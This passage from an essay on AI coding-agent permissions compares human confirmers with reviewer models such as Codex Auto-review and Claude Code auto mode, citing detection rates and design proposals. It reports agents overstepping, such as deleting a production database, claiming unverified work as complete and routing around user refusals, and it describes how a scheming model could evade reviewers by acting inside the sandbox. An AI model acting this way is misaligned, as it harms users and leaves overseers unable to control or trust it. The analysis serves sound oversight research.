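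Evidence that these judgements predict safe practice is weak. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors. Milestone ratings are competency committees' scores for a trainee's progress. They differ from entrustment levels but are based on similar evidence, often by the same people. Patients whose doctors had exam scores in the top quarter were about 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. The milestone ratings showed no such association. In *Association of Surgical Resident Competency Ratings With Patient Outcomes*, Kendrick, Thelen and colleagues (2023) also found no link between surgeons' final ratings and their patients' later complications.

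These studies suggest that supervisors' ratings do little to predict which doctors will be safest among those who complete their training. The studies include only those doctors, so they can't show what would have happened if the committees had let everyone through, and they don't show that the committees' decisions are useless. An exam marked by people who have never met the trainee seems to add information that familiarity doesn't. For software agents, this is a reason to include outside tests as well as the impressions of people who work with the agent every day.

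### The European Union's flexibility clause

The European Union has only the powers that its treaties give it. When those powers don't cover a measure needed to achieve one of the treaties' objectives, Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets the Commission propose it anyway. National governments, meeting in the Council, must agree unanimously, and since December 2009 the European Parliament has also had to consent.

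The article dates from 1957, when it was Article 235 of the treaty that founded the European Economic Community. The Community used it sparingly until October 1972, when national leaders agreed at a summit in Paris to make the widest possible use of it. It then became a basis for a monetary cooperation fund, a regional development fund and much of the Community's early environmental law. *The Transformation of Europe* (Weiler, 1991) describes a dramatic increase in the number and range of these measures. By the 1980s, the Community could use the article to act on almost any subject.

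This happened even though the unanimity rule let any government block any proposal, which is about as strong a right of refusal as a confirmer can have. The governments also had expert ministries and months to consider each measure. They mostly agreed because they wanted the measures. National parliaments had more reason to object, because their governments could now agree in Brussels to things that would otherwise have needed a vote at home. A confirmer may therefore examine a proposal carefully and still give away authority that belongs partly to somebody else. The same could happen if a developer accepts a rule that lets an agent change files a whole team depends on.

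In 1996 the Court of Justice set an outer limit, advising that the Community could not use the article to join the European Convention on Human Rights because that would amount to amending the treaty. Within that limit, the governments still made the decision.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in its Lisbon Treaty ruling of 30 June 2009. It objected that the clause could apply to almost any area of EU policy, so the German parliament could not have foreseen its uses when approving the treaty. The Court therefore required both chambers, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, to approve each use before Germany's representative could agree to it. Similarly, a user who accepts a broad allow rule can't foresee all its uses.

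A German law passed that September put the ruling into effect. Germany's representative may not vote for the measure, or even abstain, until parliament has passed a statute approving it. The ban on abstaining matters because an abstention doesn't prevent unanimity in the Council. If parliament does nothing, the representative has to vote no, which blocks the grant.

The Union has used the clause much less since then, but the ruling may not be the main reason. Later treaties gave the Union explicit powers over the environment and other subjects, so it needed the clause less often. Taking authority back is harder than granting it. Repealing a measure normally requires a new Commission proposal and another unanimous vote, so a government that regrets its consent can't withdraw it alone.

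### What it costs to withhold authority

Holding on to more authority has drawbacks, although the FAA's experience could suggest that a confirmer should always do so. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) show this in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, which reports an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan. They worked with the provincial government and 600 procurement officers, who buy everyday supplies such as paper for public offices. Normally an officer chooses a purchase and submits the paperwork, and a monitor in the government's accounting service must approve it before the supplier gets paid.

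The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. One group received more autonomy, one could earn bonuses for good performance, one got both and one got neither. Officers with more autonomy had cash for small purchases they could make without the monitor's prior approval. They also got a shorter list of the documents a monitor could demand for other purchases.

Autonomy alone lowered the prices officers paid by about 9% with no loss of quality, so an office with a fixed budget could buy roughly 10% more. The effect was larger where monitors tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses made little difference overall. They worked only where monitors did not cause delays, apparently because officers waiting for approval could do little to get a better price.

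The monitors could usually do harm just by delaying approval. They might have been blamed for approving an improper purchase, but they did not pay the higher prices that came with slow approval. The FAA was in the opposite position, because approving on time pleased the manufacturer and a mistake harmed passengers.

The result is strong evidence that approval can be expensive, since random assignment rules out the explanation that better officers simply had more autonomy to begin with. It doesn't show that every check should be removed, because the officers bought cheap, standard goods and the cash limit capped what they could spend without approval, much as Armesto and Kolb's travel rule caps the price of a rebooking. At worst, an officer overpaid for a box of paper. A 9% average saving wouldn't be worth it if the same freedom occasionally let someone lose a database. The experiment also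 can't show whether monitors would have picked the right officers to trust, because the government had agreed to the change in advance and the officers didn't have to ask for their new authority.

### What separates deciding from formally approving

The table compares the confirmers on four conditions that affected how real their decisions were.

| Confirmer | Independent information | Time to judge | Cost of a wrong approval to the confirmer | Practicable refusal |
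| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA, for MCAS | Little, because Boeing chose what to highlight | Little, with 24 engineers for all of Boeing | Blame, but only after an accident | Weak, since managers overruled specialists |
| Medical programme | Direct observation and exams | Months or years | High for a supervisor who remains responsible for the patient | Easy to extend supervision, hard to fail someone |
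| EU governments before 2009 | Their own ministries | Usually months | Low, as much of the lost power was their parliaments' | Strong, since one vote was enough |
| Punjab's monitors | Mostly the officer's documents | As long as they liked | Possible blame, but none of the cost of delay | Strong, since delay was enough |

Independent information seems to matter most, because without it a confirmer can't use the other three well. With more time, the FAA might have studied more of what Boeing sent, but Boeing had left out the simulator result. But information alone isn't enough. In 2023, the FAA had its own data from hundreds of inspections, and an official still drew the wrong conclusion because nobody had plotted the trend.

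A confirmer must face consequences for wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals. One who suffers only for approving too much will stall, as some of Punjab's monitors did, while one who suffers only for delay will approve too readily. Engineers in the FAA's Boeing office worked in a culture that Gates, quoting the inspector general, describes as "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules". The user of a coding agent is in some ways better placed than the monitors or the engineers, because they bear the consequences of both mistakes, although they feel the effects of refusing first.

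Refusal is practical if the confirmer can accept its consequences. Medical supervisors can say "not yet" and keep working with the trainee, so refusal is routine. The FAA's specialists had to reject a design that Boeing was already building, then defend the decision on appeal. The German law was the most radical because it made refusal the default. That would suit a permission that few people need, but users would probably turn off a coding agent that refused routine commands such as `npm test` by default and made them hard to approve.

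Four cases can't establish how much each condition matters, especially since they differ in many other ways. The Council met most of the conditions and still approved a great deal, which may have been what its members wanted. The conditions allow a confirmer to decide, but they can't guarantee that the decision will protect everyone it affects.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Reporting a problem could hurt a Boeing representative's career, and asking for help can hurt a trainee's reputation. Software agents have no career or reputation to protect, but their training may give them other reasons to keep quiet. Congress could make it illegal to pressure Boeing's representatives, but an agent that hides a problem because its training rewarded finished tasks needs to be trained differently.

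Liability also works differently for agents. One former Boeing engineer recalled that under the older system, representatives knew they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would. Boeing paid $12 million in a 2015 settlement with the FAA, though the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee considers that sum insignificant beside the company's profits. An agent has no livelihood to lose and can't pay damages, so any penalty has to fall on its user or developer, and it affects the agent's behaviour only if one of them changes the agent or its permissions.

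The biggest difference with AI systems may be how many requests they can make and how quickly. The FAA gave Boeing a net 51 additional tasks in about three years and struggled to keep track of them. A coding agent can ask for that many permissions in an afternoon. No organisation could convene a committee for each request, so the careful procedures hospitals use for promotion make sense only for a few broad grants of authority.

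A developer can give an agent the same emergency a thousand times in a sandbox to see how often it makes a mistake, which a hospital can't do with a trainee. The FAA needed eight months of alternate weeks to compare two groups of inspectors, while a company could run a similar comparison on past tasks overnight. But the result would apply only to the version tested. An update can replace the model behind an agent while every allow rule stays in force, whereas a doctor remains largely the same person after promotion.

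Authority is also much easier to take back from software. The FAA needed more than three years to end one engineer's appointment, and EU governments need a unanimous vote to repeal what they agreed. A Claude Code user can remove a rule before the agent's next action, and some proposed systems would demote an agent automatically. This should make it safer to grant authority on trial, provided somebody is watching for signs that it has gone wrong.

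## Letting a second model confirm in place of a person

Few users watch a coding agent closely enough to notice when it goes wrong, so in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began giving much of the monitoring to a second model. This model can approve or refuse individual actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, without asking anyone.

Code review is changing in a similar way. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, now lets an AI reviewer approve code changes from its maintainers. Meta uses a related system for low-risk changes.

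### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 and calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Codex keeps the same sandbox, and a request goes to the reviewer only if it would otherwise have paused for the user's approval.

The reviewer is a separate Codex agent. It receives the exact request and a short version of the conversation, including the main agent's visible messages but not its hidden reasoning. It considers what the user wants, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects, and it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. If it refuses, Codex must find a materially safer way to continue or ask the user. The user can then approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer examines the retry too and may refuse it again.

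Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. In manual mode, the user would have received all 720 requests.

An approval rate of about 99% is weak evidence of how careful a reviewer is, whether the reviewer is a person or a model. Dangerous requests are rare in OpenAI's traffic, so the company also tested its reviewer on synthetic ones. The reviewer refused 90.3% of those in which an agent overreached, such as by weakening security or doing something irreversible.

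### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a similar reviewer as a research preview on 24 March. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August.

In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit the project without review, with a few exceptions, and narrow allow rules still apply. Most other actions go to a classifier, which has to judge whether the user authorised the action. It isn't enough for the action to help with the task. For example, the classifier should treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to make the fix.

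Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool results before the classifier reviews an action, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision with a rationale that might sway a user. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, receives the main agent's visible messages.

The classifier has a fast filter that blocks anything doubtful and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the filter blocked. In Anthropic's March tests, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%. Anthropic accepted the lower detection rate in order to have far fewer interruptions.

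After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. If the classifier gives no verdict, the action doesn't run.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans. By late November it was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan and cloud provider, although organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for the US health privacy law HIPAA still start in manual mode. oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026) reports that, since a release on 4 December, an unattended run ends with an error if auto mode can't check an action.

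### The argument for replacing the confirmer

The argument has three premises:

1. People miss most dangerous requests.
2. A second model misses fewer of them.
3. With fewer interruptions, people are less likely to turn the checks off altogether.

It concludes that the second model should confirm requests in people's place.

People seem to miss most dangerous requests in ordinary prompts, judging by Anthropic's 1,053 testers. But this can change with the prompt, since the volunteers who saw Hossain and colleagues' fuller version refused about two thirds of unsafe actions.

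The same study strongly supports the claim that a model misses fewer dangerous commands than a person does. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its detection rate stayed flat in long sessions. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, so the testers would have added little as a second check.

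Auto mode also lets an agent work longer, which gives it more chances to do something dangerous. In the study, the testers let through 910 commands and the classifier let through 116. At those rates, an agent could attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions under auto mode before more of them got through than with the testers.

The advantage depends on what the dangerous actions look like. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous instructions, and their result was by far the worst:

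| Dangerous actions tested | Reviewer | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Anthropic's | 94.3% |
| Synthetic overeager actions | OpenAI's | 90.3% |
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Anthropic's | 89% |
| 52 real overeager actions by Claude | Anthropic's | 83% |
| Unsafe actions after ambiguous instructions | Anthropic's | 19% |

The 83% is rough because 52 cases are so few. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%.

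The 19% describes the whole permission system, which missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the study's 253 actions never reached the classifier because they were file edits that auto mode allows without review. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because developers can inspect them later through version control. The study dates from April, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

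*Shall We Approve?* also found a smaller benefit. On one set of tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval. On another, in which harmless-looking commands ran harmful code, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the runs with auto mode and those without approval used different agent programs, and the classifier was an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's. But within Claude Code, harm on the second set fell from 62.7% to 6.9% when the researchers installed a reviewer that first ran each command in an isolated copy and examined its effects. That suggests the classifier failed mainly because, like a human approver, it couldn't see what the code would do.

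Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. The company had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, rating how much harm each involved and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

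These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have had the same rate of serious harm overall. Auto mode was also not yet the default, so users had chosen their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

The premise about turning off the checks is plausible but has the least direct evidence. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures showing that the use of unrestricted modes fell after they introduced reviewer models. People who used to read every prompt carefully may switch to auto mode too, which Anthropic concedes is "arguably a regression" for them.

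The trade could still be worthwhile. If a careful user catches 95% of dangerous commands and auto mode catches 89%, the careful user loses six percentage points by switching, while someone who had turned off all checks gains 89. That gain would offset the losses of nearly 15 careful users, provided all their agents attempt similar numbers of dangerous actions.

### From single commands to standing grants

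Even if all three premises are true, they support the conclusion only if a confirmer's whole job is to catch dangerous requests. A confirmer also gives consent. A model can predict whether the user would agree, but even a correct prediction isn't the user's consent.

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. The classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising it. One such mistake was to take the user's approval of an earlier action as standing permission for similar ones.

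That is a good reason not to assume the 89% figure holds for proposed allow rules. To judge a rule, the classifier would have to determine how far the user's consent extends, and most of its known mistakes came from getting that wrong. Neither company has published a test of its reviewer on proposed rules.

The results support using a model to make some standing grants unnecessary. A user who would have accepted a rule allowing every `git` command, just to stop the prompts, can leave each command to the reviewer instead. Auto mode already sets aside the broadest allow rules, such as those for `python`, so a user who had many of them could end up with an agent that has less authority than before, even though it asks less often.

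### Shared errors, responsibility and hidden intent

A reviewer that resembles the agent may make the same mistakes. If a model misreads "clean up the project" as permission to delete something, a related model may misread it the same way. Anthropic's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5 but can fall back on the agent's own model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable.

The March results fit this worry, since the classifier missed 17% of Claude's own overeager actions but only 5.7% of the synthetic data leaks, though the real actions may have been more ambiguous. These detection rates already include any errors the two models share, so the worry doesn't cancel the advantage over the average tester. But it does mean a reviewer's results with one agent may not hold for another. A widely used reviewer can also make the same mistake for all its users, whereas careless people are more likely to miss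 different things.

Responsibility is a harder problem. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how members of Anthropic's team look for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverted changes. Under the heading "You land it, you own it", responsibility stays with the person who merges the code. This isn't unfair in itself, since people are often responsible for work they delegate. But a user of auto mode may be responsible for an action they never saw, approved by a reviewer whose policy they have never read.

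Fama and Jensen's reason for separating proposals from approval applies to the developer, which supplies both the agent and the reviewer but bears little of the loss if the reviewer wrongly approves something. The developer has a more immediate interest in avoiding interruptions, because customers notice them every day. An outside body could reduce this conflict of interest by testing the reviewer and publishing its detection rate.

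Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming". A model that hides its aims could make a harmful request look ordinary, or avoid the reviewer by acting inside the sandbox, where 93% of the actions in OpenAI's example took place.

A human confirmer would have the same problem, because they too would see a harmless-looking request and not the actions inside the sandbox. The objection is therefore little reason to prefer a person, but it is a strong reason to add other safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning. Anthropic points out that this monitoring complements its classifier, which can still stop a model that conceals its reasoning if the action itself breaks a rule.

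### What people still decide

People currently write the reviewer's policy, but most of them work for the developer. Companies can replace part of OpenAI's policy. Anthropic lets users specify which systems they trust, what the classifier should block and which exceptions it should allow, but they can't change the instructions for interpreting a user's consent.

What users say they consent to also affects how often an agent oversteps. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code never overstepped when the task included a declaration of what the user consented to. When the researchers removed the declaration, its rate of overstepping rose to 17.1%.

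A limit that must hold every time should not depend on a classifier. In Claude Code, a boundary the user states in conversation can be lost when the program shortens a long session, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which applies in every mode, when the user needs a firm guarantee. Users can also require a confirmation prompt before particular commands, such as `git push`, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

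A person who chooses auto mode gives the agent standing permission to take any action the reviewer approves. Claude Code ignores an instruction to start in auto mode if it comes from a project's settings files, so an agent cannot give itself this mode by editing them.

However, many of Claude Code's manual prompts now include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the current command and leaves later ones in the session to the classifier. As with the offer of an allow rule, the user sees this option while work is waiting for their approval.

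### Have users confirmed the new default?

Vonk (2026) had already chosen auto mode for his own work, but in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* he objected that "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Ganglani (2026) complained in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that Anthropic had made the change "quietly". That isn't quite fair, because Anthropic announced it a week in advance and shows a notice in the first affected session.

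Notifying users of a change is not the same as getting their confirmation. Anthropic did propose the change to some users who had set another default, asking whether they wanted to switch and leaving the setting alone if they declined. But users who had set nothing started in auto mode without being asked. Their silence should not count as consent to a developer's change if it would not count as consent to an agent's request for authority.

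The old default, manual mode, needed no grant of authority from these users because it left each decision with them. Auto mode lets the agent take actions without asking that previously needed their approval. By the definition used here, the change extended the agent's authority for most of these users without their confirmation, even if auto mode makes them safer.

A software update can shift authority away from the user without any request from the agent. In *Claude Code*, Alders (2026) describes a July update that let the agent continue if the user didn't answer its question within 60 seconds. Anthropic later fixed this.

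GitHub instead made a related feature optional. In July 2026, turning on its Code Quality service also made Copilot, its AI assistant, review every proposed change. GitHub (2026) reversed this on 7 August, the day Anthropic announced its new default, because users had said that adding a reviewer should be their choice. GitHub later made Copilot able to approve changes, but left this off by default, according to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

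Anthropic could have asked everyone its one-time question. Many people would probably have accepted without reading it, but those who cared could have refused before the agent's authority changed.

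## Designs that help people refuse bad proposals

Asking people before changing an agent's authority protects them only if they can recognise a bad proposal and are willing to refuse it. Several design choices could help with one or the other. Most of the evidence comes from one-off approvals and other kinds of advice, so applying it to standing grants of authority is partly a matter of judgement.

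### Fewer and larger decisions

If too many prompts cause habituation, the obvious remedy is to ask less often and about larger decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, which gives some hope that people look harder at larger decisions.

But a larger decision hides more detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one step. People may also not realise they are missing errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible failure. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident, in some cases because they had run only generic checks. Late review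 can also waste work, since one early mistake may spoil everything after it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough; the prompts that remain also have to be easier to judge. In Yan's study, the participants who wrote their own rules saw fewer prompts but blocked the least overreach.

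### Proposals outside the task in progress

When a user's work has stopped, they have a strong reason to accept any proposal that would restart it. One practitioner Salerno and colleagues interviewed described having three hours to deliver something and deciding, "I'm not going to read anything."

When a command needs permission, the software could ask the user to approve or refuse only that command. It would save any proposed rule for a later review, perhaps once a week, when refusing it would not delay any work. Silverlock's Grant Review Loop goes further by never applying an approved change to the task that prompted it.

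There is good indirect evidence that holding proposals for a later review helps people refuse bad ones, since people approve more requests when they are in the middle of something that needs the permission. The drawback is that the same prompt keeps coming back until the review. By then the user may also have forgotten why the agent needed the command, so the software has to save some context with the proposal.

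### Narrow grants that expire

A narrow grant limits the damage if the user's judgement was wrong. In Silverlock's example, an agent can read three named tables for ten minutes, and its credential expires by the time the task ends. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to an overly broad sandbox configuration, which gave the agent write access to production during a development task.

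Users don't seem to mind narrow requests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 81.3% of respondents said they were more likely to grant access with clear bounds, and 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. But the limits are difficult to express. Programmers can name a command and a folder, but most people would rather say "never spend money", so software has to work out which actions spend money. Yan tested a language model on this task with 120 tools. When a simulated user banned a category of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category.

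An expiry date ends forgotten grants, though by Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning it can strengthen the agent's position at renewal. Starting the renewal a week or two before the old grant expires would avoid most of this problem. A grant should probably also end when the model behind the agent changes, because the evidence supporting it came from the old model.

### Letting the confirmer amend a proposal

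A user who can only accept or refuse may grant far more authority than they wanted to. The prompt could instead offer several scopes, such as this command once, `git log` for a week, or all `git` commands in this project. Berke and Johnson's location study suggests that people choose sensibly between two levels of access when they can see both. But whoever writes the options still has a lot of influence over the choice, and offering several hardly helps if the narrowest lasting one is "all `git` commands".

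People also need more than one way to refuse. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Every extra option takes time to read, though, so this suits a weekly review better than a prompt that appears every few minutes.

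### Showing what the proposal would change

People can refuse a dangerous proposal only if they can see the danger. Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt, including the conventional one and the fuller one with a log of earlier steps. Each version except the last added information to the one before it.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Median decision time |
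| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

The last version stated the combined effect of the action and the steps before it, for example that an attachment contained raw invoice data and would go to the auditor. It didn't call this a violation, so the reader had to compare the stated effect with the original instruction to send only totals.

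Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, since the adjusted difference between the last two versions was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people did no better with the rearranged version. Both fuller versions were also much more tiring than the short description.

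For an allow rule, the equivalent would be neutral wording with a list of consequential actions the rule would newly permit, especially ones the agent hasn't yet taken. The list for `git log` would be short and unremarkable, but a list for `python` could never be complete, which is a good reason to refuse that rule. Users may, however, treat a few examples as the full list or trust a summary that is wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people catch deliberately false summaries, but haven't yet run such a test.

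### Evidence from outside the agent

Boeing chose what the FAA would look at, and an agent that describes its own record can likewise choose what its reviewers see. For *Soei* (2026), Khan and K S, two researchers at Intel, examined 45 real coding sessions in which agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code. In 186 of these cases (57.8%), nothing had verified the work between the edit and the claim. Many of the items may have been fine, but the claim of completion was no assurance of that.

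Software that records what happened provides better evidence. The approval system in *Shall We Approve?* runs a command in an isolated copy of the computer and reports which files and network connections the command affected. The report is about 99% smaller than the raw record and lists what the system could not observe. A language model reads the report, but a person could use a similar one.

Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from, without relying on the agent's account. It flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2%). When the monitor could block actions, one test agent carried out unauthorised actions in 6 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs, down from 104. With partial records, the monitor caught only 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

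Complete records can expose sensitive data. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw log records across 16 of the 45 sessions. An organisation that keeps full logs to judge its agents has to protect those logs, or record actions without their contents.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Better information helps only if people use it, so researchers have tried cognitive forcing, which means designing interfaces that make people think before they can accept a recommendation.

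Much of this work builds on an experiment that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

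| When the AI was wrong about the ingredient | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI | 64% | 48% | |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't remove it, since people with no AI still did far better on meals where the AI was wrong. Over all the meals, people were no more accurate with the forcing designs than with the immediate suggestion. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking gained significantly from forcing. Participants also tended to like and trust a design less if they did better with it when the AI was wrong, so a developer who picks a permission prompt by user satisfaction could easily end up with the least protective one.

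Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists forcing and second opinions among the methods with positive effects. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Plans are closer to permission proposals than meals are. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

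Ghosh and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. People who answered those questions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changed steps, but not significantly fewer than the control group. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the drafts accurately than the control group (odds ratio 0.45). Participants rated doing both exercises as more helpful than answering the assumptions questions alone, though it worked no better.

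A permission prompt could offer "I can't tell" as an answer that counts as a refusal, but many users might not choose it even when it was true. In experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who saw AI advice were much less likely to admit that they didn't know an answer. Paying them for accuracy raised these admissions only modestly, so raising the stakes may not help much.

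*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. An extra question won't help a user who has no practical way to find out what a rule covers. It seems better to make that information easy to find first, and to require extra deliberation only for serious standing grants. For those, the user could write down what they are willing to allow before they see the agent's proposal.

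### A second confirmer

For serious grants, such as access to payments or a production database, an organisation can require two people to agree. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that an overseer not benefit from the approval. For instance, a developer with a deadline might propose the grant, while someone responsible for the database decides.

If two people each catch 60% of bad proposals and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. If each also refuses 10% of good proposals, the pair refuses 19%. But the mistakes may not be independent, especially if one person knows that the other has already approved. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, pairs of students followed wrong instructions about as often as students working alone. The second person should therefore decide without seeing the first person's answer. Even then, two people who read the same misleading summary may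 both believe it.

The arrangement takes at least twice as much staff time, and someone who works alone has no colleague to ask. A second model could fill that role, but it would have the same problems of shared error and consent as other model reviewers.

### Harmless test proposals

None of these designs shows whether the people using it refuse bad proposals. An organisation can find out by inserting excessive proposals that have no effect if approved. The share refused is an estimate of the detection rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. The software should also tell the person straight away that they missed it, since people learn to distrust bad advice mainly when they find out it was bad.

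A few tests show little about how well a person detects bad proposals. Someone who refuses nine out of ten could still have a true detection rate as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. For a more precise estimate, a company would need to combine results from many people or collect them over a long period.

The tests also add to the number of prompts, and people may learn to recognise which ones are tests. A user might approve a real proposal because it looks so absurd that they assume it is a test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could reuse to evaluate staff. Reporting only a team's overall rate would reduce that risk but make it harder to help a particular person. Despite these problems, test proposals are the most valuable design here, because they can show whether the other designs work.

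### What a track record can prove

An agent's proposal may cite a long record without harm. Suppose every action has the same independent probability p of causing harm. The probability of n harmless actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on an agent's rate of harm is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 100 clean runs, the bound is about 3%. The true rate may be far lower, but an agent that causes harm in 3% of runs would complete 100 clean runs about once in 21 attempts, and one that causes harm in 1% of runs would do so 37% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

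*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes promotion thresholds for agents that help release software. An agent starts by only making recommendations, then acts with approval, then acts alone within narrow limits, and finally can release software by itself, subject to a kill switch and continuous audit. The last column below gives the same kind of 95% bound for an agent that only just meets each threshold.

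| Promotion to | Requirement | What the record can't rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting with approval | 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations | Wrong 28% of the time |
| Acting alone within narrow limits | 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions | Disagreement 20% of the time |
| Releasing software by itself | 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments | Failure 10% of the time, violations 3% of the time |

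The earlier thresholds may be good enough. An agent that acts only with approval can be wrong fairly often if the approver is careful. A narrow limit might let an agent undo a release only if it has reached at most 20% of traffic. The last threshold is much harder to defend for a system where one violation could be disastrous. The case study by Baqar and colleagues doesn't test that threshold, because their agents never reached that level and some of the reported results are simulated.

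The bound also assumes that the team chose the 100 runs in advance. If the team instead waited for 100 clean runs in a row, an agent with a 3% violation rate would eventually produce them, after about 670 runs on average. Near-identical runs are also weaker evidence. Hossain and colleagues note that 240 cases in their own tests came from scripted variants of a few dozen templates and so don't count as 240 independent attacks.

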